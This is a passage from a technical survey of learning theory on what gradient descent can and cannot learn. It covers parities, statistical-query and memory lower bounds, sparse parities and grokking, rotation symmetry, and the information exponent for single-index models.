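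| 32-bit floating point | about 1/17 million | 2.1 million | 1.9 × 10^15 |

In batches smaller than 1/(8ρ), each example's share of the average is large enough not to be lost in rounding. The other threshold comes from sampling error, which makes the average of a batch differ from the average over the whole source by about 1/√b. Once this difference is well below ρ, the batch average gives the network no more information than a statistical query would.

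Between the thresholds, rounding hides single examples but not the random deviation of the whole batch. Abbe and colleagues could not determine whether SGD can exploit that deviation. In bfloat16, most batch sizes that engineers use fall in this gap. In 32-bit arithmetic, nearly all fall in the range where SGD has full power in principle, so the SQ lower bound for parities doesn't prove that ordinary 32-bit training must fail to learn parities.

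Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, write that the hardness result for parities applies to mini-batch SGD only under limits on gradient precision and batch size. They also point out that a standard network can compute a parity with a number of units proportional to n, so the difficulty lies in finding the weights.

### Storing the answer to a query in a weight

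The proof for larger batches turns a sequence of gradient steps into a program whose basic operation uses one step to record the answer to one query.

Suppose the query is the average of Φ(x) over the examples in the batch with label 0, where the other examples count as zero. Take a model with one weight w, which starts at 0:

f_w(x) = 1 − w · Φ(x).

At w = 0 the model outputs 1 for every input. With the loss ½(f_w(x) − y)², examples with label 1 contribute nothing to the gradient because the model already predicts them correctly. An example with label 0 has an error of 1 and contributes −Φ(x). The gradient is therefore minus the answer to the query, so one step of size 1 sets w to the answer.

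For example, let Φ(x) be the third input bit. If one example in a batch of four has label 0 and a third bit of 1, the weight becomes 0.25. The model w · Φ(x) works the same way for a query about examples with label 1, because it starts by outputting 0 everywhere. Training handles queries about label 1 on odd steps and label 0 on even steps.

To run a whole algorithm, the network uses separate weights for each query and a clock weight for each step. The clock weights start at 0. The model's initial output is offset slightly from 1 to 1 + 2ρ, so every example, even one labelled 1, pushes the current clock weight up. Once a clock weight has risen, the network switches to the weights for the next query, and the earlier answers stay unchanged.

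The next query usually depends on earlier answers, so a subnetwork reads those answers from the weights and computes the query. Any computation that runs in polynomial time corresponds to a circuit of polynomial size, and each gate in the circuit becomes a unit. As in the network for single examples, these units stay in flat regions of their activation function, so training cannot alter them. After the final step, the network computes the learned rule from the stored answers and outputs the rule's prediction for each new input.

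### Recovering one example from many averages

This is enough to imitate SQ learners. To go further, the network has to reconstruct individual examples from batch averages, which it can do by counting exactly if ρ is small enough. The fraction of examples in a batch with some property is a multiple of 1/b, so an answer with an error below 1/(2b) determines the count. Storing answers in weights requires rounding four times finer than the accuracy of the answers, which gives the condition ρ < 1/(8b).

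The procedure writes each example as a string, with the label in front, and builds up a prefix bit by bit. Here is a run with four input bits and batches of four:

| Step | Prefix so far | Counts in a fresh batch | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 of 4 has label 1 | choose 0, which has probability 3/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 of 4 start with 0, and 1 of these continues with 1 | choose 1, which has probability 1/2 |
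| 3 | 01 | none start with 01 | try again |
| 4 | 01 | 1 of 4 starts with 01 | read off the rest |

In every step the network also counts, for each later position, how many examples start with the prefix and have a 1 there. In step 4 only one example starts with 01, so each count is 0 or 1, and the counts are the remaining bits of that example. If they are 0, 1 and 1, the string is 01011, which is the label 0 followed by the input 1011. The procedure chooses each bit in proportion to the counts, so the example it returns has exactly the same distribution as a fresh draw from the source.

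The theorem keeps the number of examples polynomial, but gradient descent can still need far more examples than the algorithm it imitates. The proof guarantees that the procedure recovers an example within 10(n + 1) queries on average, whatever the data source. For uniformly random bits and batches of 31, about seven queries are enough. Alternating between labels roughly doubles the number of steps, so the network sees more than 400 examples for each one it recovers. Elimination on 50 bits needs 60 examples, and imitating it would take about 840 steps and 26,000 examples.

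### Reusing the whole training set

Full-batch gradient descent avoids this waste. It uses the same m examples at every step, so the network can count how many strings start with 1, then how many start with 11 and 01, and continue until it has listed every example. Abbe and colleagues proved that, if ρ < 1/(8m), full-batch gradient descent can imitate any learner that uses m examples, with no extra examples and no added error.

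For the 60 examples that determine a 50-bit parity, the required precision is 1/480, so rounding to multiples of 1/512 is fine enough, and the extraction takes 2 × 60 × 51 = 6,120 steps. This method uses exactly as many examples as elimination. Each doubling of the training set requires only one more bit of precision, so 50,000 examples need 19 bits.

It is much harder to show that full-batch gradient descent is limited to SQ power. The proof has to cover every query the method might make, as it does when an SQ learner reuses one sample, so the number of examples needed grows in proportion to T × p instead of its logarithm. With a million weights, 10,000 steps and ρ = 1/256, the condition requires about 3.6 × 10^15 examples before the constant factor, far more than any real training set contains.

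Abbe and colleagues leave open whether full-batch gradient descent can imitate any learner with smaller training sets even at a fixed precision, perhaps by using a larger network or more steps. They expect similar results for multi-pass SGD but have not proved them.

### How many bits the weights must hold

One-pass SGD carries only the weights from one step to the next, so the memory bound in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* applies to the weights. A network that learns parities on n bits this way must store at least n²/25 bits in its weights, unless it sees exponentially many examples.

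The core of Raz's proof treats each memory state as a record of linear equations about the hidden subset. To reach a particular state that records n/5 independent equations, the learner needs about n/5 examples whose inputs come from one particular small set. Each such example has a probability that is exponentially small in n, so the chance of reaching this state is about 2^(−cn²) for some constant c. A learner with too few bits of memory has too few of these states to be likely to reach any of them. The harder part of the proof shows that any learner with little memory behaves almost like one whose states record equations.

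For 1,000-bit inputs, the network that Abbe and Sandon built for parities stores 1,001,000 bits, about 25 times Raz's minimum. Part of that difference is avoidable because elimination can use only about n²/4 bits, or 250,000 here, by simplifying its equations as they arrive, as Raz notes.

Abbe and Sandon proved that a learner needs exponentially many examples to learn parities if it can change fewer than n/24 bits of memory per example, at positions fixed before it sees the example, however much memory it has in total. For 1,000-bit inputs, the limit is about 41 bits per example. SGD therefore fails on parities if it updates only a few weights at each step.

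Raz's theorem does not cover methods that reread their data, because a stored training set acts as extra memory that the theorem does not count. Garg, Raz and Tal proved a weaker bound for learners that read the same stream of examples twice. According to *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023), they showed that such a learner needs either memory on the order of n^1.5 bits or a number of examples exponential in √n.

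### Artificial networks and lower bounds

These theorems prove that certain networks exist, but those networks are very different from the ones engineers train. Their starting weights encode a complete program, their activation functions are custom-designed, and the step size in the single-example version is deliberately chosen to overshoot. Abbe and colleagues warn against reading their result as an explanation of deep learning's success. They suggest that even mild limits on the starting weights could greatly reduce what gradient descent can learn, and cite a proof that its abilities can change significantly if the network's output must be close to zero before training.

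For every efficient learning algorithm there is a network that imitates it, but no single network can imitate them all. For any function that a computer can evaluate efficiently, there is a learner that ignores the data and returns that function. A network that imitated every learner would therefore have to learn every such function, which standard cryptographic assumptions rule out.

The closest Abbe and Sandon come to a universal network is one that works within a bound n^c, fixed in advance, on the number of examples and the time per example. For large enough n, this one network can solve every learning problem that some algorithm solves within that bound. It runs all short programs side by side, tests each on new examples and keeps the most accurate.

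"Large enough" is a severe condition here. The network considers only programs of at most log(log(n)) bits, to limit how many it must run. For 1,000-bit inputs, this is about three bits. Including a one-kilobyte program would require inputs of at least 2^(2^8000) bits. Such a network could never be built, but its mathematical existence still limits what anyone can prove about gradient descent.

Suppose someone proved that single-example SGD cannot efficiently learn some class of efficiently computable functions on any network of polynomial size. Because SGD can imitate every efficient learner, no efficient algorithm could learn the class from examples. But if P equalled NP, meaning that computers could efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check, an efficient algorithm could learn the class by searching for a small circuit that fits the examples. By the counting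 argument for finite classes, this circuit would also predict well on new inputs. The lower bound would therefore prove that P differs from NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

This is why Abbe and Sandon conclude that "negative results about deep learning cannot be obtained without further constraints." The SQ bound for parities still holds because it assumes a limit on the information that reaches the learner, whatever the learner then computes. A lower bound that applies to gradient descent but not to all algorithms has to assume some limit on batch size and precision, the number of weights that change at each step, memory, or the kind of network and starting weights.

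## Why do ordinary networks fail on parities and similar targets?

Ordinary networks start from random weights, unlike the networks that imitate Gaussian elimination, whose initial weights encode a program. Ordinary networks fail to learn random parities once the inputs reach around 30 bits, mainly because their gradients are almost the same whichever parity produced the labels.

### The signal in a gradient

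Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how much the average gradient depends on the target. Fix the weights w, and let g(x) be the list of derivatives of the network's output f_w(x), one for each weight. With squared loss, the hidden subset S affects the average gradient only through the correlations E[χ_S(x) g(x)] between these derivatives and the labels. By Parseval's identity, the squared correlations of one derivative with all 2^n parities add up to its mean square. If S is random, the expected square of each correlation is therefore that mean square divided by 2^n. Adding up the entries gives

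expected squared signal = G² / 2^n,

where the signal is the part of the gradient that differs between parities and G² is the mean squared length of g(x). The same expression is an upper bound for other common losses, such as the hinge loss for yes-or-no labels, and it holds for every architecture.

For 50 bits, the typical signal is G/2^25, or about 3 × 10^(−8) times G. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of b examples, and the sampling error is about G/√b while the network's predictions are still off by about 1. With 1,000 examples the error is about 0.03 G, a million times larger than the signal.

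| Bits | Signal as a share of G | Examples needed to shrink the sampling error to that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 1 million |
| 30 | 0.00003 | 1.1 billion |
| 50 | 0.00000003 | 1.1 × 10^15 |

The last column equals the number of distinct inputs, so a learner with that many examples could use a lookup table. Spreading the examples over many small steps doesn't help, because errors from separate batches cancel no faster than errors within one large batch.

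The experiment in the 2017 paper fits the table. For each n, the researchers drew a random parity, which involves about half the bits, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 10n rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. About 3n/2 ReLUs can represent any parity, so the network was large enough to represent the target. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at about 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

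Networks also struggle with parities of more natural features. In another experiment, each input was a set of k small images, each showing a straight line, and the label was the parity of the lines' slopes. One network scored each image and another combined the scores. Training slowed as k grew, and with enough images there was no visible progress after 20,000 steps. Networks that also received the slope of each line as a training label did much better after only 2,500 steps.

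These results explain the failure but don't prove that it must happen. The calculation concerns the average gradient over the whole data source, but Abbe and Sandon point out that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on individual examples. The impossibility proof that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite assumes that every gradient contains a tiny error, which can take any form, as in the SQ model.

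### Parities on a few bits

Later experiments used parities of only k of the n bits, with k small. On 50 bits, there are 19,600 parities of three bits, out of 1.1 quadrillion in total. With 19,600 candidates, the same calculation gives a signal of G/140 instead of G/2^25. A batch of 20,000 examples can reveal a signal of G/140.

A statistical query learner needs on the order of n^k queries of constant tolerance to learn a parity of k out of n bits. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found that on small problems SGD can get close to this without any built-in preference for targets that depend on few bits. The experiments covered every combination of 10, 20 or 30 input bits with parities of two, three or four bits, along with 15 network designs, three loss functions, three kinds of random starting weights and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. In each case, at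 least one of four step sizes led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 20% of 25 runs. Transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16.

The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, but the exponent rose on larger inputs, so the gap to the SQ bound widened. Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights drift from their initial values before SGD has processed enough examples to identify the relevant bits.

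The networks also learned from data with some wrong labels, in some cases reaching 100% accuracy. This is good evidence that they were not using a form of Gaussian elimination, which fails when some labels are wrong.

### Progress that the loss curve hides

In most of these runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. One might guess that SGD wanders at random until it happens upon the right subset. Several observations count against this:

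- Random search is most likely to succeed on its very first try. In a million runs, no network succeeded much earlier than the typical time.
- Runs that shared the same starting weights but saw different examples finished at similar times. The timing depended mainly on the starting weights.
- Many units searching independently would find the subset sooner than a few. Widening the network to as many as 3 million units brought no such speedup.

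Barak and colleagues showed instead that the gradient points toward the right bits from the start. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the label is the product of the k relevant bits. Take a single ReLU whose weights are all 1 and use the loss −y · f_w(x). The unit is active when at least half of the bits are +1, so the gradient entry for weight i is

−E[y · xᵢ · A(x)],

where A(x) is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. If bit i is relevant, it appears in both y and xᵢ and cancels, which leaves the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits. If bit i is irrelevant, y · xᵢ is a product of k + 1 bits. A majority vote correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits, so the relevant weights receive larger gradients.

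The exact formulas for majority votes give these sizes for 51 bits:

| Bits in the parity | Gradient for a relevant weight | Gradient for an irrelevant weight | 1 / (difference)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 870,000 |

The last column gives the rough number of examples needed to tell the two kinds of weight apart, ignoring a logarithmic factor. In general, this number grows as n^(k−1). For parities of an odd number of bits, both gradients are exactly zero because a majority vote is uncorrelated with a product of an even number of bits. A network then needs a bias, a constant added to the weighted sum, to break the symmetry.

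To explain why the loss stays flat while this happens, Barak and colleagues used a simplified network that splits the input into k blocks, takes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the k sums. The hidden subset has one bit in each block. The average gradient changes only the k relevant weights, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others.

Suppose there are three blocks of 100 bits and every weight starts at 1. A relevant weight v then grows at rate v², so v = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. After 70% of that time, v is only 3.3. It has little effect on the sum of its block, because the other 99 terms add up to a random number of typical size 10, and the network's error is still about 49%. At 90% of the time, v is 10 and the error is 34%. At 97%, the error is about 0.1%. The relevant weights grow throughout training, but most of the drop in error comes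 near the end.

The same pattern appeared in ordinary networks. The relevant weights grew steadily while the loss was flat, and the loss began to fall only once they had overtaken all the irrelevant ones. With a fixed training set much smaller than n^k, networks sometimes fitted all the training examples first and learned to predict new ones only much later, a delay known as grokking. Grokking required weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

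Barak and colleagues also proved that an ordinary two-layer ReLU network learns parities of an even number of bits. However, the proof requires special starting weights and about n^(k+1) examples, considerably more than the gradient calculation suggests.

### Reaching the query bound

Kou, Gu and colleagues reduced the required number of examples to about n^(k−1) in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024). They used sign SGD, which replaces each gradient entry with +1 or −1 according to its sign, but they set entries too small to be reliable to 0.

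Their network adds up units of the form a · (w · x)^k, where a is fixed at +1 or −1 and the weights start at random signs. For a parity of two bits, four units are enough, because

(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂,

and each square appears twice, once for each overall sign of the weights. A trained network therefore needs units that have weights ±1 on the relevant bits, zeros elsewhere and the right sign a.

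Training produces such units by shrinking the other weights toward zero. Each step multiplies a weight by 1 − η and then adds η times the sign of its update. If a has the right sign, the update for a relevant weight has the same sign as the weight, so a weight of 1 stays at (1 − η) + η = 1. An irrelevant weight has an average gradient of zero, so it only shrinks. With η = 0.1, it falls below 0.00003 of its starting value in 100 steps. If a has the wrong sign, the updates oppose the relevant weights, and the whole unit shrinks toward zero. About half the units start with the right sign, so a few times 5^k units are enough, however many bits the input has.

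The batch must be large enough to make the signs reliable. At the start, a relevant gradient entry is smaller than the sampling noise of a single example by a factor of about n^((k−1)/2), so averaging it out takes about n^(k−1) examples. The number of steps grows only as k log n. For 50 bits, the figures below leave out constants and logarithms:

| Bits in the parity | Candidate subsets | Fewest labels that could identify one | 2024 proof, n^(k−1) | 2022 proof, n^(k+1) |
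|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 11 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 15 | 2,500 | 6.3 million |
| 4 | 230,300 | 18 | 125,000 | 310 million |
| 5 | 2.1 million | 22 | 6.3 million | 16 billion |

Kou and colleagues count each gradient entry of each example as one query, for a total of about n^k, which matches the SQ bound. Counting each batch average as one query leads to the same conclusion. A query with tolerance τ can rule out at most 1/τ² parities, and the batch averages here have a relative accuracy of about n^(−(k−1)/2). Each average can therefore rule out about n^(k−1) of the roughly n^k candidates, so about n averages are necessary. The network has a constant number of units with n weights each and trains for on the order of log n steps, so it uses on the order of n log n averages, only slightly more than necessary.

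The proof relies on an activation function that raises its input to the power k, so the designer must know how many bits matter. Kou and colleagues say that extending the proof to ReLU or sigmoid units would be challenging, and they warn that sign SGD may do worse if the data's coordinate system is unknown.

### The cost of treating all inputs alike

The signal calculation averages over many parities. It leaves open whether a network could learn one particular parity, say of bits 3, 17 and 40, much faster than the rest. In a fully connected network every first-layer unit receives every input. If the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, shuffling the input positions only shuffles the names of the weights. The network's chance of learning the parity of bits 3, 17 and 40 is therefore the same as for any other three bits, and no single choice can be an easy exception.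 (The parity of all n bits has no such companions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a recurrent network, which reads its input one bit at a time, can learn it.)

Plain SGD has a larger symmetry. When the starting weights are Gaussian, rotating all the training and test inputs leaves the distribution of the network's predictions unchanged. The output of a first-layer unit with weights w depends on the input x only through w · x, and each update adds a multiple of x to w. Rotating every x therefore rotates every update in the same way. If the starting weights are rotated too, w · x has the same value at each step as it had without the rotation, and the rotated starting weights are as likely as the original ones. This holds for any depth, width, momentum and step size.

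Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, showed that rotation symmetry can greatly increase the number of examples a learner needs. If the label depends only on whether one of d inputs exceeds a threshold, then for every learner with this symmetry there is an input distribution on which it needs a number of examples proportional to d/ε to reach error ε. A good feature-selection method needs only on the order of log d. Ng's experiments used logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no labels, with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 inputs, one of them relevant. With a penalty on the squares of the weights, which respects rotations, the error approached 50% as the number of inputs grew. With a penalty on their absolute values, which doesn't respect rotations, the error stayed low.

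*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) compares fully connected networks with convolutional ones, which apply the same few weights at every position. In its simplest example, each input has a single nonzero entry, +1 or −1, in a random position, and the label is the sign of that entry. If no training example has its nonzero entry in position 7, flipping the sign of position 7 leaves the training set unchanged. The trained fully connected network is therefore as likely to answer +1 for an input with +1 there as for one with −1, so it is right half the time on such inputs.

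With d = 1,000 positions and 500 training examples, at least half the positions are missing from the training set, so the error is at least 25%. Reaching an error of 1% takes about 3,900 examples. A convolutional network can multiply every entry by one shared weight and add up the results, so it needs only one example to set the sign of that weight.

Their main example has a larger gap. The inputs are Gaussian, and the label indicates whether the squares of the first d/2 entries add up to more than the squares of the rest. A fully connected network trained by SGD needs a number of examples proportional to d², while a convolutional network needs a constant number. Roughly, the d² arises because a learner with the rotation symmetry does equally well on every rotated version of the task, so it effectively has to find out which half of the directions counts as the "first half". Specifying this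 takes d²/4 numbers, or 250,000 for d = 1,000. The convolutional network is built to add up squares within each half, so it only has to learn which half gets the plus sign.

Li and colleagues also improved on Ng's result by finding one task that is hard for all algorithms with the symmetry. Ng chose the hard problem after fixing the learning algorithm, so a different step size or penalty might have made the same problem easy. Li and colleagues' experiments used 32 × 32 colour images, either random noise or photographs, labelled by whether the first colour channel was stronger than the second. Convolutional networks with 10 channels per layer consistently beat fully connected ones with thousands of units per layer.

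Not all training methods respect rotations. Adam, the usual optimiser for large models, rescales each weight's update separately, so its behaviour depends on the coordinate system. It still treats all input positions alike, and Li and colleagues proved a smaller gap for such methods, d examples against a constant number. Sign SGD also depends on the coordinates. This dependence helps Kou's network because the bits of a parity lie along the coordinate axes, and it is also the reason for the warning about unfamiliar coordinate systems.

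### Is sampling noise as harmful as an adversary?

The SQ model lets the oracle choose the worst error within its tolerance, but SGD's errors come from random sampling. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) collects problems where SQ bounds greatly overestimate the number of examples needed because of this difference. One is estimating the average of random d × d matrices, with the error measured by how much the error matrix can stretch a vector. SQ bounds suggest a number of examples polynomial in d, but averaging on the order of log d examples is enough, and SGD can compute the average. Another is finding a hidden direction in noisy matrices, where the SQ bound suggests d² examples but gradient methods need only about d.

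Barzilai and Shamir give a simple example with d inputs, each +1 or −1 at random, where the label is a copy of one of them. A wrong input matches the label on 40 examples with probability 2^(−40), so even with a million inputs, 40 examples almost certainly rule out all but the right one. The number of examples needed grows only as log d, and they cite a proof that SGD on a simple, sparsely connected network also needs only on the order of log d steps.

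An oracle can also answer queries about whole vectors, as a gradient step requires, with the tolerance limiting the length of the error. The natural query asks for the average of y · x, with each y · x scaled to length 1. The true answer is 0.001 in the right position and 0 everywhere else, so an oracle with tolerance 0.001 may return all zeros, which reveals nothing. Barzilai and Shamir proved that any learner in this model needs at least ½τ²d queries at tolerance τ, which is 5,000 here when τ is 0.1. Random sampling error does much less harm because it spreads over all million positions, so the right one still stands out.

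The problem comes from this version of the model more than from statistical queries in general. This version treats a gradient with a million entries as a single vector and allows the oracle to put its entire error into one entry. A learner that asks about each input separately needs a million queries, but each query can have a tolerance of 0.4, and by Hoeffding's inequality the same few hundred examples can answer them all.

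### SGD as a random walk

Barzilai and Shamir derived a lower bound for standard SGD without noise added to its gradients. It covers targets that depend on the input only through one or a few directions, and any network whose first layer is linear, including deep ones.

The idea is easiest to follow for a network whose first layer has one unit with weights w. On example x_t, the gradient for w is a_t x_t, where the slope a_t is the rate at which the loss changes with w · x_t. After T steps of size γ,

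w_T = w_0 − γ (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_T x_T).

If the inputs were Gaussian and the slopes were constants, w would follow a random walk with no preferred direction. Its alignment with the target's hidden direction u (the cosine of the angle between them) would stay around 1/√d. For d = 10,000 that is 0.01, and the predictions would be almost unrelated to the target.

Real slopes depend on the current example and on all earlier ones. The proof shows that the same conclusion still holds if a few rare examples don't dominate the updates. Barzilai and Shamir measure how much they can dominate with the gradient condition number, which is the largest possible squared slope divided by the average squared slope. (For wider layers, they use the direction in which the average is smallest.) The condition number is at most 4 if the slopes always have a size between ½ and 1, but it is 10,000 if the slope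 is 1 on one example in 10,000 and 0 on the others. In the second case, a single unusual example can turn the weights toward the target.

As long as the condition number stays moderate, only the average gradient can give the random walk of the weights a consistent direction. Suppose the average gradient has length at most ψ while the alignment is small. Over T steps, it moves the weights by at most Tψ, while the random part of the movement grows as √T. The average gradient's contribution can exceed the random part only after about 1/ψ² steps, and the theorem guarantees that the alignment stays small until then.

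Barzilai and Shamir studied the target sin(u · x), a continuous counterpart of parities, where the inputs are Gaussian and u has length √d. When a unit's weights point in another direction, the positive and negative parts of the wave nearly cancel over the inputs, so the average gradient is tiny. If the weights are perpendicular to u, the gradient's size is at most (1 + √d) e^(−d/2), which is about 2 × 10^(−21) for d = 100.

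On this target, the loss of a two-layer network trained by standard SGD changes by only an exponentially small amount for at least exp(d^(1/3)) steps, except with a tiny probability. The bound is about 22,000 steps for d = 1,000, 500 million for d = 8,000 and 10 trillion for d = 27,000, and it outgrows every polynomial. It applies only when d is above some unspecified value. The exponent 1/3 could be any number below ½, because the proof needs d to exceed a multiple of (log T)², where T is the number of steps. The network fails even if its units compute sines, so that a single unit with the right weights would match the target's form.

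This was the first proof, without assuming adversarial errors, that standard SGD fails on periodic targets. It covers SGD with one example per step, a step size of at most 1/d and the loss −y · f_w(x), though Barzilai and Shamir expect the results to extend to larger batches. They worked out the consequences for Gaussian inputs, so the theorem on periodic targets does not cover parities on bits.

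The condition number also separates ordinary networks from the artificial ones that learn parities by imitating other algorithms. In those constructions some gradients are exactly zero, so the condition number is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. It is an open question whether the condition number stays moderate in every network that engineers would use.

### Hard to descend without bad minima

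In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attributed gradient descent's failures on hard targets to uninformative gradients and doubted that bad local minima were the cause. A bad local minimum is a weight setting that no small change can improve, although much better settings exist elsewhere. In September 2026, Furman and colleagues proved for one family of models that a target can be hard to learn even when there are no bad local minima.

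Tree tensor networks combine inputs in pairs along a tree. Each node takes two short lists of numbers and returns a new list. To compute each entry, the node multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other and takes a weighted sum of the products. If the list (1, 0) represents the bit 0 and (0, 1) represents the bit 1, a node with suitable weights can compute any logical operation on two bits, including exclusive-or. A tree of exclusive-or nodes computes a parity, so tree tensor networks can represent targets that statistical-query algorithms cannot learn efficiently.

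Furman and colleagues proved that, for any target the tree can represent, a local minimum is also a global minimum if its weights have the smallest total size among all settings that compute the same function. Even without this condition, a path leads from every imperfect setting of the weights to a lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way. They checked the main theorems with the proof assistant Lean.

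The remaining obstacles are saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some direction. For parities on n bits, Furman and colleagues found a saddle at a half-learned solution where the loss falls no faster than the distance moved to the power n/2. For 50 bits this is the 25th power, so moving a distance of 0.1 lowers the loss by on the order of 10^(−25), a slope too slight for gradient descent to follow.

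The simplified network of Barak and colleagues has a milder form of this problem. When its weights are near zero, its loss depends on the product of the k relevant weights. If each is 0.1, the product is 0.001 for three bits and 10^(−10) for ten. In both models, several weights must be right at the same time before any of them reduces the loss much.

The proofs concern the population loss of tree networks and do not show how long SGD would spend near such a saddle. Furman and colleagues conjecture that other hard targets produce similar saddles.

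## How many examples does it take to find a few relevant directions?

A parity is hard to learn because its label is independent of any smaller set of the relevant bits. Many other targets also depend on only a few features of the input, but their labels carry partial information about each feature. The form of this information determines how many examples gradient descent needs.

Theorists usually study the question with Gaussian inputs, whose d entries are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. A single-index target has the form

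y = h(z), with z = u · x,

where u is an unknown direction of length 1. The function h, called the link function, turns the one relevant number z into the label. With h(z) = z this is linear regression, and with h(z) = max(0, z) the target is a single ReLU. With h(z) = z² it is phase retrieval, the problem of reconstructing a signal from measurements that have lost their signs. A multi-index target depends on the input through several such numbers, one for each of r directions.

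*Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) reports that finding r relevant directions in d dimensions to within an error ε takes on the order of dr/ε² examples. A learner with unlimited time can do this by testing every candidate on a fine grid of directions, but the grid grows exponentially with d. Computationally efficient methods may need far more examples, depending on the link function.

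### The information exponent

The simplest estimate of u is the average of y · x over the training examples. If h(z) = z, its expected value is u. With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 examples, the sampling error has length 0.32, so the estimate's alignment with u is 0.95.

If h(z) = z², the inputs x and −x have the same label, so their contributions to the average of yx cancel and the average is close to zero. A learner can instead average y times the product of each pair of input entries, which gives a d × d matrix whose leading direction is u.

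Neither method works for h(z) = z³ − 3z. The averages of z³ · z and 3z · z are both 3, so the two terms of the link function cancel in the first method. The second method fails because x and −x have opposite labels but the same products.

Hermite polynomials describe this pattern. The first three are He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1 and He₃(z) = z³ − 3z. For Gaussian z, they are uncorrelated with each other, and the average of He_k(z)² is k!. They serve the same purpose for Gaussian inputs as parities do for bits, because every link function with a finite mean square is a weighted sum of them. The weight on He_k is proportional to the correlation

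c_k = E[h(z) He_k(z)].

The information exponent is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which c_k is not zero. It is 1 for z and for a ReLU, 2 for z² and |z|, and 3 for z³ − 3z.

### Why the start of training is slow

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) introduced the information exponent in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* and used it to predict how many examples one-pass SGD needs. The calculation below follows a simplified version from *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023).

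Train a single unit h(w · x) that already has the right link function, and rescale its weights w to length 1 after every step. Use the correlation loss, 1 − h(w · x) y. If m = w · u is the alignment, the average of He_j(w · x) He_k(u · x) is k! m^k when j = k and 0 otherwise. The population loss therefore depends on the weights only through m:

L = 1 − (c₀² + c₁² m + c₂² m²/2! + c₃² m³/3! + …).

Random weights start with an alignment m of about 1/√d, or 0.032 for d = 1,000. Higher powers of such a small number are negligible, so the first nonzero term after the constant dominates. The average pull toward u is the slope of that term, which is proportional to m^(k−1). Ignoring constants, the pull is 1 for k = 1, 0.032 for k = 2 and 0.001 for k = 3.

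The gradient on a single example is a multiple of x, so its length is about √d, and nearly all of it is perpendicular to u. A step of size γ raises m by about γ m^(k−1). It also makes w longer, and rescaling w to length 1 lowers m by about γ² d m/2. With the best step size, the net gain per example is

m^(2k−3) / (2d).

Doubling the alignment therefore takes about d / m^(2k−4) examples, again without constants. At the starting alignment of 1/√d this equals d^(k−1).

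For k = 3 and d = 1,000, the first doubling of the alignment, from 0.03 to 0.06, takes about a million examples, which is three quarters of the total. The next doubling takes 250,000 and the one after that 62,500. For k = 2, every doubling takes about d examples, and it takes about ½ log₂ d doublings to get from 1/√d to 1, so the total grows as d log d. For k = 1, the early doublings take few examples and the total is about d.

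Ben Arous and colleagues proved these three rates up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that once the alignment is substantial, the rest of training takes at most on the order of d examples, so for k of 2 or more, almost all the data is used in the initial search.

Their lower bound assumes weights of fixed length and, for k = 3, a step size of at most about d^(−3/2), or 0.00003 for d = 1,000. Barzilai and Shamir removed the fixed-length assumption and allowed larger steps, using the random-walk argument described earlier. They proved that standard SGD on a two-layer network needs at least about d^(k−1) examples, or d when k = 1, for any step size up to about 1/√d. The theorem assumes the correlation loss and a bounded target, so it covers z² exp(−z²), whose information exponent is 4, but not z³ − 3z, which is unbounded.

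The information exponent describes how the number of examples needed grows with d, and it can be a poor guide at a particular d. Adding 0.01z to z³ − 3z lowers the exponent from 3 to 1. But at the start of training, the new term contributes only 0.0001 to the gradient toward the relevant direction, compared with 18/d from the cubic term. The cubic term therefore contributes more until d reaches about 180,000.

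### Smoothing the loss

Damian and colleagues shortened the search by running one-pass SGD on a smoothed loss, which replaces the loss at w with its average over random points around w. The points lie up to d^(1/4) from w, or 5.6 for d = 1,000, before they are rescaled to length 1. Because the loss on a single example fluctuates from point to point, averaging cancels much of the noise, while the pull toward u weakens much less.

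With the widest smoothing, this advantage lasts until the alignment reaches about d^(−1/4), which is 0.18 for d = 1,000. After that, the earlier formula applies, and for k = 3 the next doubling of the alignment takes d/m², or about 32,000 examples. In general, the total number of examples is about d^(k/2) instead of d^(k−1).

Damian and colleagues also proved that this is close to the best possible for learners limited to correlational queries, which use the label only by multiplying it by a function of the input. Such a learner needs a tolerance of about d^(−k/4) or smaller unless it makes exponentially many queries. By the usual rule that n examples give a tolerance of 1/√n, that tolerance corresponds to about d^(k/2) examples.

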